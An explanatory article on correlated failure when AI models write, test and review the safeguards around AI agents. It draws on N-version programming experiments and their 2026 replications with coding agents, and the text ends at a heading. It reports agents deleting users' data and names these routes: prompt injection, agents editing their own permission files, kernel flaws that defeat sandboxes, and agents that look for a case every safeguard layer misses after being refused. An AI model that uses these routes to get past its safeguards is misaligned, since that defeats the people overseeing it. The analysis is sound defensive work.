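# Correlated failure when AI systems write the safeguards for AI agents

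## What safeguards surround an AI agent, and how much of their code do AI systems write?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit files or call online services, often on a computer that holds somebody's work. Developers therefore surround agents with safeguards, software that limits or checks what an agent can do. AI models now write much of the software at the companies that build agents, which may include safeguards. This could lead to correlated failure, in which two or more components fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their faults were independent. If one kind of model writes a safeguard, writes its tests and reviews the result, a case that this kind of model tends to overlook may get past all three.

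Fortune (2026) reported that users of an AI agent named OpenClaw had seen it take damaging actions that nobody intended, such as deleting email accounts and other data. Users also reported prompt injection, an attack in which someone feeds an agent malicious instructions. The attacker may hide these in material the agent reads while working, such as a code repository. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's in-house attack team, treats this indirect route as the main threat to coding agents, which write software. A coding agent commonly runs with the same permissions as the person who started it, so it can delete anything that person could.

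### One deletion, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder, and the agent proposes to delete an old draft. The model cannot delete the file itself. It produces a text request that names a tool and the file, and the program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request. A permission check, a filter and a sandbox may all stand between the request and the disk. Products differ in the order of these layers, and some lack one.

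A permission check is code that decides whether a given user or agent may take a given action. It considers only who is asking, what the action is, and what the action would affect. NVIDIA recommends arranging such rules in tiers. The top tier is a company-wide list of forbidden files, which no user can override. The next tier lets the agent read and write freely inside its workspace, the folder that the user has opened to it, except for configuration files. The third tier is a short list of specific exceptions, and the check refuses everything else unless a person approves that one action. The old draft is inside the workspace, so the check allows the deletion without asking the user.

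A filter inspects a command, an input or an output and blocks what it classifies as dangerous. It relies on the wording, and perhaps on the conversation that led up to it. For a deletion, a filter might check whether the command would delete far more than the user meant. The request here names a single file, so the filter allows it.

The sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. The deletion reaches it as a running program's request to the operating system to remove a file at a certain location, without the original wording or context. The sandbox checks only whether its rules permit changes at that location. Here they do, so the draft is deleted.

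Much of the value of layering comes from these differences in the information each layer uses. A filter may misread an oddly phrased command, but the sandbox still applies its rule to the resulting file operation, regardless of phrasing. The sandbox does not help if the agent picks the wrong file within the workspace, because changes there are permitted and a rule about locations does not distinguish an old draft from the only copy of a thesis. Only the filter or the user might catch that mistake.

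The most common safeguard is the user. NVIDIA notes that developers mostly manage the risk by having a person approve the agent's actions, and that people who must approve actions all day start approving them without reading them. Its guidance therefore tries to make approvals rare. It also recommends requiring a new approval for each potentially dangerous action instead of remembering earlier ones, because an approval that was sensible once may later allow a harmful action.

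### Rules in the harness and rules in the operating system

The harness can enforce a rule itself, or it can leave enforcement to the operating system. The two arrangements fail in different ways.

A harness can intercept a tool request and inspect its arguments before anything runs. But coding agents are designed to write and run programs, and according to NVIDIA, the harness cannot monitor or control a program once it is running. A rule that forbids a certain tool may therefore fail to stop an approved tool from calling it. The operating system works at a lower level, and its restrictions cover every process in the sandbox, however the process started. For this reason, NVIDIA considers controls in the harness alone insufficient. With good operating-system rules in place, it even considers blocks on particular commands redundant, though still useful in case someone has set up the sandbox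 incorrectly.

In practice, many products apply the sandbox only when the agent uses the command line, and leave file editing and search to checks in the harness. The same deletion could therefore run inside or outside the sandbox, depending on which tool the agent chose. NVIDIA recommends sandboxing the whole development environment and everything it starts.

Two further points in NVIDIA's guidance bear on shared failure. First, a harness often keeps its lists of allowed and forbidden commands in ordinary files, sometimes in the workspace where the agent can write. An agent that can edit those files can change its own limits, so NVIDIA wants such edits blocked, with no option for the user to approve them, and wants only a person working by hand to change the settings. Second, many common sandboxes, including Apple's Seatbelt, Windows AppContainer and Bubblewrap on Linux, share the kernel,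 the core of the operating system, with the machine they protect. A flaw in that kernel can defeat the sandbox however carefully its rules were written. Running the agent in a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, removes that dependence but is somewhat slower. NVIDIA describes this overhead as frequently modest compared with that of running the language model.

### Safeguards that are themselves models

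The sandbox is entirely ordinary code, as are most permission checks. Anyone with access can read the rules in this code, and the same input generally produces the same result. It fails on cases its author did not foresee.

Some filters match commands against written patterns. Others are classifiers, models that developers train to sort text into categories such as harmful and harmless. Google lists classifiers among its measures against abuse of its Gemini models, along with "in-model protections", which are part of the model itself. A classifier can recognize a dangerous request even if no programmer anticipated its wording. But nobody can tell in advance by inspecting it which wordings it will get wrong, and text written to mislead a language model may mislead the classifier too.

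An AI system can write a permission check as a programmer would, and one can then ask what the author overlooked. But a classifier's judgements come from training, and hardly any of them are written in its code. If the classifier and the agent belong to the same model family, meaning that one developer built both with shared data and methods, they may share blind spots even if a person wrote all the code that connects them.

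### One oversight, three times over

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to write a filter that enforces a simple rule: an AI agent must not destroy files outside its workspace. This rule is the filter's specification, the statement of what a program must do. The coding agent interprets "destroy" as "delete" and writes a filter that recognizes only deletions. The filter does not stop the AI agent from overwriting a file with an empty one, which also destroys the contents.

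The developer then asks the same kind of model for tests. It interprets the same sentence in the same way and writes thirty test deletions, some inside the workspace and some outside. The filter handles all thirty correctly. Finally, the developer has another copy of the model review the filter and its tests. The reviewer also interprets the specification that way, compares the code with it, and finds nothing missing. The filter has now passed its tests and a nominally independent review, but the code, tests and review all rely on the same interpretation of one word.

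A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let A be the event that the filter mishandles some dangerous case, B the event that the tests do not expose the error, and C the event that the reviewer misses it. If the three are independent, the chance that an error survives is the product

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C).

With an invented figure of 5% for each, that comes to 0.0125%, or one dangerous case in 8,000. In general, however, the second and third factors must be conditional:

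P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

If the tests and the reviewer miss exactly the cases that the filter misses, both conditional probabilities equal 1, and the result is 5%, or one case in 20. That is 400 times worse, although each component's own error rate is unchanged. Detecting the difference therefore requires checking whether the components err on the same cases.

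Failures are correlated when the probability that components fail together exceeds the product of their individual failure probabilities, whatever the cause. A common-mode failure is a correlated failure with one shared cause, such as the misread word in the example or a kernel flaw that defeats every sandbox running on that kernel. Components can also fail together without a shared cause, because some cases are hard for anyone who attempts them.

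The layers around an agent offer some protection here, since a sandbox that blocks all changes outside the workspace would stop both the overwriting and the deletion. But this protection fails if the sandbox's rules come from the same misreading, which could happen if one model wrote both the rules and the filter.

### How much of the code AI writes

How common this arrangement is depends first on how much code AI systems write. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the most detailed account in *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. It reports that as of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code.

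The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated code that no person wrote by hand. Its leaders have given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". When it polled 130 members of its research teams in March 2026, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would without AI, and the company suspects that even this was somewhat high.

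The caveat about productivity matters less for correlated failure, because a line that made nobody more productive still needs checking, and Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. A more relevant problem is that a line count gives every line equal weight. A permission check might take up a few hundred lines in a codebase of millions, so the company-wide share of code written by Claude would barely change whether Claude wrote the whole check or none of it.

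OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar number in 2026, saying that AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) notes that this could mean either that AI produces 80% of the lines or that it plays some part in 80% of the work, if only by completing or suggesting code. Brockman added that it was hard to know what percentage AI does not write, which, according to the article, is closer to the second meaning.

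Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) gives the share as 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. Human developers review this code, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Most of it presumably comes from one model family, since Google's engineers use the company's own Gemini models, though some Google DeepMind staff may reportedly use Claude Code too. A high share of AI-generated code does not necessarily mean that AI runs the whole process. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated while humans remain involved, and that there is no significant end-to-end acceleration.

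These three percentages measure different things, and all come from companies that sell coding models. The Next Web cites the machine learning engineer Han-Chung Lee, who argues that companies typically produce such internal figures to hit adoption targets that nobody can independently audit. Numbers from elsewhere are lower. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) reports the survey and notes that nobody has measured the share for the whole industry.

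AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026) measured AI authorship more directly, by counting the pull requests (proposed code changes) that named an AI agent as co-author. Across a million open-source repositories, the share of pull requests that did so rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026. This method misses changes whose authors used an agent without crediting it, so the true share is probably higher.

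Outsiders know less about whether people or AI wrote the code at the large developers, even where that code is public. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 41 core contributors to the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models estimate how long each merged change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, up from 2% a year earlier. This is consistent with heavy use of AI, but the estimates do not show whether a person or an AI wrote any particular line.

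None of these figures separates safeguards from other code, and no developer appears to publish a share for safeguard code alone. The closest is a remark about one product by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, who said at a conference in June 2026, "Claude Code, 100% written by Claude Code." Claude Code includes a harness with permission checks, so the remark, taken literally, covers some safeguards. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code by hand’*, also reports that Claude instances review proposed changes at Anthropic and a Claude product scans for vulnerabilities, while a human still gives the approval. One model family therefore acts as author, reviewer and security scanner, much as in the invented example.

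Cherny's 100% can't safely be extended to safeguards in general, because the published figures don't show whether people are more involved in writing security code than other code. The sandboxing mechanisms in Seatbelt, AppContainer and Bubblewrap also predate coding agents, so people wrote their original code. A coding agent is more likely to write the lists of permitted files and network addresses, and the code that starts the sandbox with those lists. A mistake there would make the sandbox enforce the wrong rules, even if the underlying mechanism worked correctly.

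## Why do separately written programs fail on the same inputs?

The filter that stopped only deletions passed its tests and review because the filter, tests and review all relied on the same reading of one word. An obvious remedy is to have someone else write a second filter from the same specification. Engineers used this idea long before language models could write code. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs them side by side and takes the majority answer. If there are only two versions and they disagree, neither has a majority, but the disagreement still shows that something is wrong. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish railway signals in the Gothenburg area turned red if two programs gave different results.

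Using several separately written versions of a program is appealing because they would rarely fail together if their failures were independent. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, two would fail together on one input in a million, and three on one in a billion. Some proponents concluded that the individual versions need not be especially good, and one suggestion was that hobbyists could supply them by mail order. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson pointed out that all such arguments depend on independence, and they tested that assumption.

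### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for the same task, a simple anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar echoes, checks fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition, for example, is whether a set of echoes fits inside a circle of a given radius. Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification to remove ambiguities that another research group had found when using the task in an earlier experiment.

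The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, but they could consult any reference book. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the correct outputs, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each program, because a shared set might have removed the same fault from all of them and hidden the effect the researchers were looking for.

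They then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. To decide whether each output was correct, they used a 28th program as the reference, or oracle. It had already gone through several million tests. Each input required 241 true-or-false results, and a program failed on an input if it got any of them wrong or crashed.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. The average program failed on about 7 in 10,000 inputs, six never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99%. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students, says 24 of the original programs failed at least once, but the original table shows 21.

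Knight and Leveson used each version's failure rate to calculate how often two or more versions would fail on the same input if their failures were independent. Their figures imply about 126 such inputs in the million. The actual number was 1,255, about ten times as many. Eight versions failed at once on two of those inputs. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

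Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs, so attending the same lectures does not explain the overlap. Version 7, from Virginia, failed on just 71 of the million inputs, and two of the Irvine versions failed on all 71. One of those two failed on only 427 inputs in total, so by chance it would most likely have shared none of Version 7's failures.

Knight and Leveson traced the failures to 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. One shared fault was in checking whether three points lie on a straight line. They do when the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student left out the same case, even though none of them had misread the specification. This fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of the inputs that caused the second to fail.

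Programs that share a mistake do not always fail together, though. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is harmless in exact arithmetic but gives wrong results in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. That fault made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. Different faults can also cause joint failures. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson noted that many of the faults behind joint failures looked unrelated, and that some were in entirely different parts of the programs. A system that relies on one program to cover for another therefore depends only on how often the two fail together, whether or not they share a bug.

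### The dispute over the experiment

The 1990 paper responded to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Their main complaint was that the experiment had not tested the method at all. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with diversity requirements, rules that isolate the teams, and protocols for any communication between them. By that standard, the critics said, Knight and Leveson had merely collected casual classroom programs, had tested them too little, and had chosen a problem too small for much diversity. They also pointed to their own study, in which teams at UCLA wrote six versions of flight control software in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of these was identical.

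In their reply, Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument on most points. They had isolated their programmers the same way UCLA had, and some were 3,000 miles apart. Their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The count of identical faults did not show whether programs failed independently, which depends on failures on the same input. Knight and Leveson could find no sign that the UCLA group had tested for that. On the size of the problem, UCLA's specification ran to 64 pages partly because it prescribed algorithms. Knight and Leveson thought this left less room for diversity than their own six-page specification, which stated only what the program had to do.

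In a separate study of eight program versions, Leveson and Timothy Shimeall found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures. Knight and Leveson suggested, plausibly, that people who write test data are prone to the same oversights as people who write programs. The invented filter's thirty deletion tests had this weakness.

The most persuasive evidence came from a repeat experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, in which a NASA-led team analysed 20 versions written at four universities using a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, this team, which included John Kelly, one of their critics, also found that the versions did not fail independently.

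The objection about students is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson conceded that all the university experiments had used students, and they could offer only one case as contrary evidence. An Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program that failed on some of the same inputs as that of a Virginia student with none. The programs were also only several hundred lines each, so the experiment could not show how larger systems behave.

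Knight and Leveson's results show that extra versions can still improve reliability. Across the possible groups of three, a majority vote failed about 4 times in 100,000 on average, against 70 in 100,000 for a single version. But if the versions had failed independently, the failure rates in their table would give about one failure in a million, so the vote failed more than thirty times as often as independence predicts. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) also point out, in *Modelling software design diversity*, that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

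### Inputs that are hard for everyone

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been most difficult, the answers were surprisingly similar. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given a mathematical form to the idea that different programmers find the same parts of a problem difficult. Their result shows that programs can fail on the same inputs even when the programmers have no contact and share no misreading.

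Imagine all the people who might write the program. For a given input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of their versions that fail on x. An easy input has a θ near 0, and a hard one has a higher θ. Now pick two versions at random, separately. On that particular input,

P(both fail on x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)².

For a fixed input, then, the two versions fail independently. If we already know θ(x), learning that one version failed does not help predict whether the other will.

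In use, however, a system receives many different inputs, some harder than others. Let E stand for the average over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. A single version fails with probability E[θ], and two versions fail together with probability E[θ²]. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

If the programs failed independently, the probability that two of them fail on the same input would be the square of E[θ]. The actual probability is that square plus the variance of θ, which is never negative and is zero only if every input that occurs in practice is equally hard. Eckhardt and Lee considered that unlikely in most applications.

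Suppose θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on all the others. Each version then fails on 0.1 × 1% of inputs, or 1 in 1,000. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 1 in 1,000,000 inputs. But on the hard inputs both versions fail with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and these inputs are 1% of the total, so the two versions fail together on 1 in 10,000 inputs, which is 100 times as often. The variance of θ is only 0.000099, but that is 99 times the independence term of 0.000001.

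One version's failure is evidence that the input is hard. Before any version has run, there is a 1% chance that the input is hard. Versions fail only on hard inputs, so once one has failed, the input must be hard. The next version therefore has a 10% chance of failing instead of its usual 0.1%.

Eckhardt and Lee compared this to tossing two coins. Each coin lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another, and the two conditions are equally likely. Neither coin affects the other, and each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give.

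A low failure rate is therefore no evidence of independence. Very reliable programs may fail only on a small set of awkward inputs, which is when the independence figure is most misleading. The formula describes an average over all the pairs that might have been written, so a particular pair may have no failures in common. But nobody can look up θ for a real program. Littlewood and colleagues note that measuring it would take many separately written versions, and a project that pays for two versions doesn't have enough to do this.

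### When two methods have different hard inputs

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population of programmers working in the same way. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. Suppose a manager requires one team to use method A and the other to use method B, which may differ in programming language or in testing, for example. Each method now has its own difficulty function, θA and θB, and the probability of joint failure becomes

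E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if A's hard inputs tend to be easy for B. A negative covariance would make two versions fail together less often than if they failed independently.

In the example, method A still has θA equal to 0.1 on 1% of inputs. Suppose B is just as reliable, but its hard inputs are now a different 1%. Each version still fails on 1 input in 1,000, but no input is hard for both, so they never fail together. The covariance is −0.000001, which exactly cancels the independence term.

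The benefit shrinks quickly if the hard inputs overlap. If half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A, joint failures occur on 1 input in 20,000, which only halves the rate from using the same method twice. B could share at most 1 in 100 of its hard inputs with A to reach the one-in-a-million rate that independence would give.

Littlewood and colleagues think it is reasonable to expect some gain from using different methods if the methods are equally reliable, but they see no way at present to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They report a positive correlation in the Knight and Leveson data and a negative one in an experiment they call rather contrived, which used deliberately inserted errors. They also warn against choosing a poor method just because it is different. In the example, suppose B's programs failed on 20% of the inputs that are hard for A and even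 more often elsewhere. The two methods would have very different weaknesses, but one program from each would still fail together twice as often as two programs from A.

### Majority votes and stacked layers

An AI agent's permission check, filter and sandbox can each stop an action that goes through them, so a harmful action succeeds only if all of them miss it. Such safeguards seldom use majority voting, in which two failures among three versions are enough for the system to fail. Some nuclear plants also have protection systems without voting, with two channels that can each trigger a shutdown on its own.

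The table uses the same invented difficulty as before (θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs) and compares the results with those for independent failures. Here a failure means missing a dangerous case.

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs if independent | Failures per million inputs with shared hard inputs |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Two layers, both must miss | 1 | 100 |
| Three programs, majority vote | 3 | 280 |
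| Three layers, all must miss | 0.001 | 10 |

Layers do much better than a vote in both columns, but three layers are 10,000 times worse than their independence figure, while the vote is only about 93 times worse than its own. The gap is larger for layers because their theoretical advantage comes from multiplying three small numbers together.

The difference is sharper for inputs that defeat most programs. If 60% of versions fail on a certain input, a majority of three fails on it 64.8% of the time, so the vote is worse than a single program. Three layers would all fail on it 21.6% of the time. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such inputs can limit how much voting helps, and can even make a system less reliable as versions are added. Voting can also help less than expected without such inputs. For one plausible spread of difficulty, in which no input makes more than 10% of versions fail, they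 calculated that reducing the failure rate from 2 in 10,000 to below one in a billion would take seventeen versions, compared with five if versions failed independently.

Any layer can block a harmless action by mistake, so adding layers adds false alarms. A vote avoids some of these, because a single false alarm is outvoted. With an AI agent, more false alarms could mean that people are asked for approval more often and approve more requests without reading them.

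So far the layers have differed only by chance. Suppose instead that three layers each miss 1% of dangerous cases, and that half of each layer's misses are the same cases for all three. Those shared cases make up 0.5% of all dangerous cases, so at least 0.5% get past every layer. If the layers failed independently, the rate would be 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million. The actual rate is at least 5,000 times higher.

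An improvement reduces joint failure only if it catches cases that every layer now misses. If the developer fixed every miss except those shared by all three layers, each layer's error rate would halve, but joint failure would stay at 0.5%. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would not help either, however well it did on other cases. A much weaker fourth layer, one that misses 10% of cases, would cut joint failure to about 0.05% if its misses were independent of the other three layers' misses. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that each layer of a defence should be especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. To apply that advice, a developer has to know which cases the other layers miss.

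### When something searches for the weak case

All these figures are averages over inputs typical of ordinary use. Knight and Leveson's radar data were random, not chosen to trigger bugs. An attacker may well look for an input that a safeguard handles wrongly. An AI agent could do something similar without malice if it responds to each refusal by trying another way to finish its task.

In the Eckhardt and Lee formula, E is an average weighted by how often each input occurs, and searching for hard inputs changes those weights. If someone learns which 1% of inputs are hard and submits only those, the probability that the two versions fail together rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, even though neither program has changed.

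The effect can be even larger for safeguards that are already in place. In the example with three layers, someone who tried dangerous cases at random would need about 200 attempts, on average, to find one that all the layers miss, compared with about a million if the layers were independent. Once a case has got past layers of ordinary code, it will probably get through every time until somebody repairs the fault, so the original 0.5% can't be used to predict what happens next. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish the time until the first successful intrusion from what follows it, because intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively. They still consider probability the right tool, because the owner of a system cannot know when an attack will succeed. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini also include the adversary's effort in the model in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*.

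Random testing offers limited reassurance even without an adversary. According to Littlewood and colleagues, 99% confidence that a system fails on no more than 1 demand in 1,000 requires about 4,600 tests without a failure, and 1 in 10,000 requires about 46,000. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the very highest levels of reliability, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently. Safety standards have tended to leave developers to demonstrate any benefit they claim from diversity. Random tests are also valid only if their inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, and someone searching for a weak case will send different ones.

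## Do programs written by different AI coding agents fail independently?

Two experiments from the summer of 2026 found that AI-written programs fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent. Ron and colleagues reran Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in place of the students, using a single task and a million test inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs that twelve models had written for 224 problems, with about thirty tests per problem.

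### The anti-missile program again

Each agent received the same specification and the same number of sample inputs as the students, and a short instruction that described what to deliver but suggested no algorithm. Ron and colleagues used 23 models in five harnesses: Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI Codex, Gemini and OpenCode. Each pairing of model and harness wrote the program once each in Pascal, Python and Rust, making 69 programs.

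As in 1986, a program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the main experiment, and 48 did. Of the other 21 attempts, 12 produced no usable program, 5 produced programs that crashed on startup, and 4 produced programs that gave a wrong answer. The researchers then ran the 48 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program, which they had checked with 82 separate tests.

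Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, compared with six of the students' 27. Still, 429 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, whereas about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The excess is 29.2 standard deviations.

One program makes this excess of less than four times look mild next to the tenfold excess among the students. It failed on 10,469 inputs, more than the other 47 combined, and a program that fails so often will sometimes fail on the same input as another by chance. The published figures imply that pairs involving this program account for about 85 of the 115 coincident failures expected under independence. Without it, the expected number would be about 31, and the actual number would still be 429.

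### Eighteen programs, one wrong circle

In each of the three languages, Python, Rust and Pascal, there were 419 inputs on which two or more programs failed, and they were the same inputs in all three. The counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs, from several harnesses and all three languages, failed on all 419.

These failures come from a mistake in checking two of the fifteen conditions, which depend on whether three radar echoes fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that encloses the three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three. The two circles are identical if the points form a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but they can differ greatly if the triangle is flatter. For example, the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.1) lie almost in a line. A circle of radius 1 covers all three, but the circle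 that passes through them has a radius of 5.05, so a program with this mistake would wrongly report that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 2.

One faulty program, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in Pascal, begins with a sensible check that no two points are further apart than the circle's diameter, but then computes the wrong circle. Code like this looks careful, and the acceptance tests were unlikely to expose the fault. At 419 failures per million inputs, 200 random tests have about an 8% chance of including at least one failure. Raising that chance to 95% would take roughly 7,000 tests.

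Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. The circle conditions are hard but not ambiguous, since whether three points fit inside a circle has only one answer. Two other conditions are ambiguous. They ask whether the angle between three points differs from a straight line by more than a given margin. A program can measure the angle on the inside, where it never exceeds 180 degrees, or the other way round, where it can. Both methods give the same result in exact arithmetic, but the specification prescribes a comparison function that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by a tiny fraction of their size. The methods compare numbers of different sizes, so they disagree in extremely close cases. The reference program used the first method. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro used the second and were counted as failing, although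 the specification arguably allows both.

The other recurring faults were ordinary slips, such as measuring the distance to a line segment when the specification asked for the distance to an infinite line, or leaving out a check on whether a condition applied.

### What a majority vote removed

Ron and colleagues calculated how each of the 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs would have done by majority vote. On average, a group failed on 131 of the million inputs, compared with 387 for a single program. 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

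That is a real improvement, but much of it comes from outvoting one bad program. The program with 10,469 failures accounts for about 218 of the 387. It passed the acceptance test by luck, since a program that fails on 1% of inputs has only about a one in eight chance of passing 200 random tests. A somewhat longer test would probably have caught it without any voting.

The vote did much less about the circle mistake. On the 419 shared inputs, 18 of the 48 single programs fail, or 37.5%. A group of three fails on them if at least two of its members are among those 18, which is true of 5,406 groups, or 31.3%. Separating the two kinds of failure gives this breakdown of the averages:

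| Average failures per million inputs | Single program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | 0.03 |

Voting therefore eliminated almost all failures unique to one program, but only about a sixth of the failures that many programs shared. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, the same number as a typical program with the circle mistake.

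Stacked layers would have done better, because the shared inputs would get past only the 816 groups (4.7%) in which all three programs have the mistake. The failures would still be far from independent. A typical program with the mistake fails on about 4 inputs in 10,000, and three programs that failed independently at that rate would all fail on less than one input in ten billion.

### A score for overlap

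The obvious weakness of this experiment is that it used only one specification, and most of the result came from a single piece of awkward geometry. Nogueira and colleagues used 224 programming contest problems, which they selected from 1,651 by dropping those that were too easy, too hard or too short. Every model wrote five programs for each problem in each of five languages (Python, C++, Java, C and Rust) under each of three prompts. One prompt asked for a solution, another asked the model to reason step by step, and the third asked for something unconventional. Together the models wrote 900 programs per problem, or about 200,000 in total.

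The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. Another 40% passed every test. The researchers could compare failures only among the remaining 19%, which failed some later tests.

To measure overlap, suppose a problem has T tests, and two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of them. If each program's failures fell on the tests at random, the expected number of shared failures would be

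E = F₁ × F₂ / T.

The overlap score is the number of failures the two programs actually share, minus E, divided by the standard deviation of the random case. The square of that standard deviation is

F₁ × F₂ × (T − F₁) × (T − F₂) / (T² × (T − 1)).

For example, suppose two programs each fail two tests out of ten. By chance, they would share 0.4 failures on average, with a standard deviation of 0.53. The score is 3 if they fail the same two tests, 1.1 if they share one failure, and −0.75 if they share none. Because the score accounts for how many tests each program fails, programs that fail many tests don't get a high score for that reason alone.

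The average score on ordinary tests was 2.04 across all pairs. On a typical problem, about 66% of pairs overlapped significantly more than chance would explain.

The score is calculated as if all tests were equally hard, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that the programs contain the same mistakes. To check whether they did, the researchers read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen problems. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of those patterns came from the same flawed approach. The task was to work out how values on a grid were connected, and the flawed approach relied on totals such as the grid's dimensions while ignoring where the values were.

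In another problem, 254 programs ran out of time on large inputs because they worked through a long series of steps one at a time instead of using a direct formula. Four models wrote 209 of those programs.

### Why edge cases look worse

The researchers separately scored edge cases, which are inputs at the limits of what a problem allows, such as the largest permitted list or the smallest permitted number. For these inputs, the average overlap score rose to 3.39, and the share of pairs with significant overlap rose to 72%. Nogueira and colleagues think that edge cases expose a limited set of difficult conditions, so programs that get them wrong tend to do so in the same places. For example, every program that is too slow will fail on an input of the maximum size, however else the programs differ.

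The explanation is plausible, but the scores exaggerate the increase. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests get the maximum score, √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. With ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of 20.6 edge cases, the maximums are 3 and about 4.4. The degree of overlap that scores 2.04 on the ordinary tests would score roughly 3.0 on the edge cases, so most of the rise to 3.39 could come from having more tests. Having more tests also makes it easier for an overlap to reach statistical significance.

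Even after this correction, using the same model for both programs makes more difference on edge cases than on ordinary tests. On ordinary tests, two programs by the same model scored 0.36 higher than two programs by different models. On edge cases the gap was 0.78, and the longer list would explain only about 0.53 of that. For GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI and one of the strongest in the experiment, the gap on edge cases was 1.47. A strong model seems to avoid the mistakes that weaker models share but still repeat its own.

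### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

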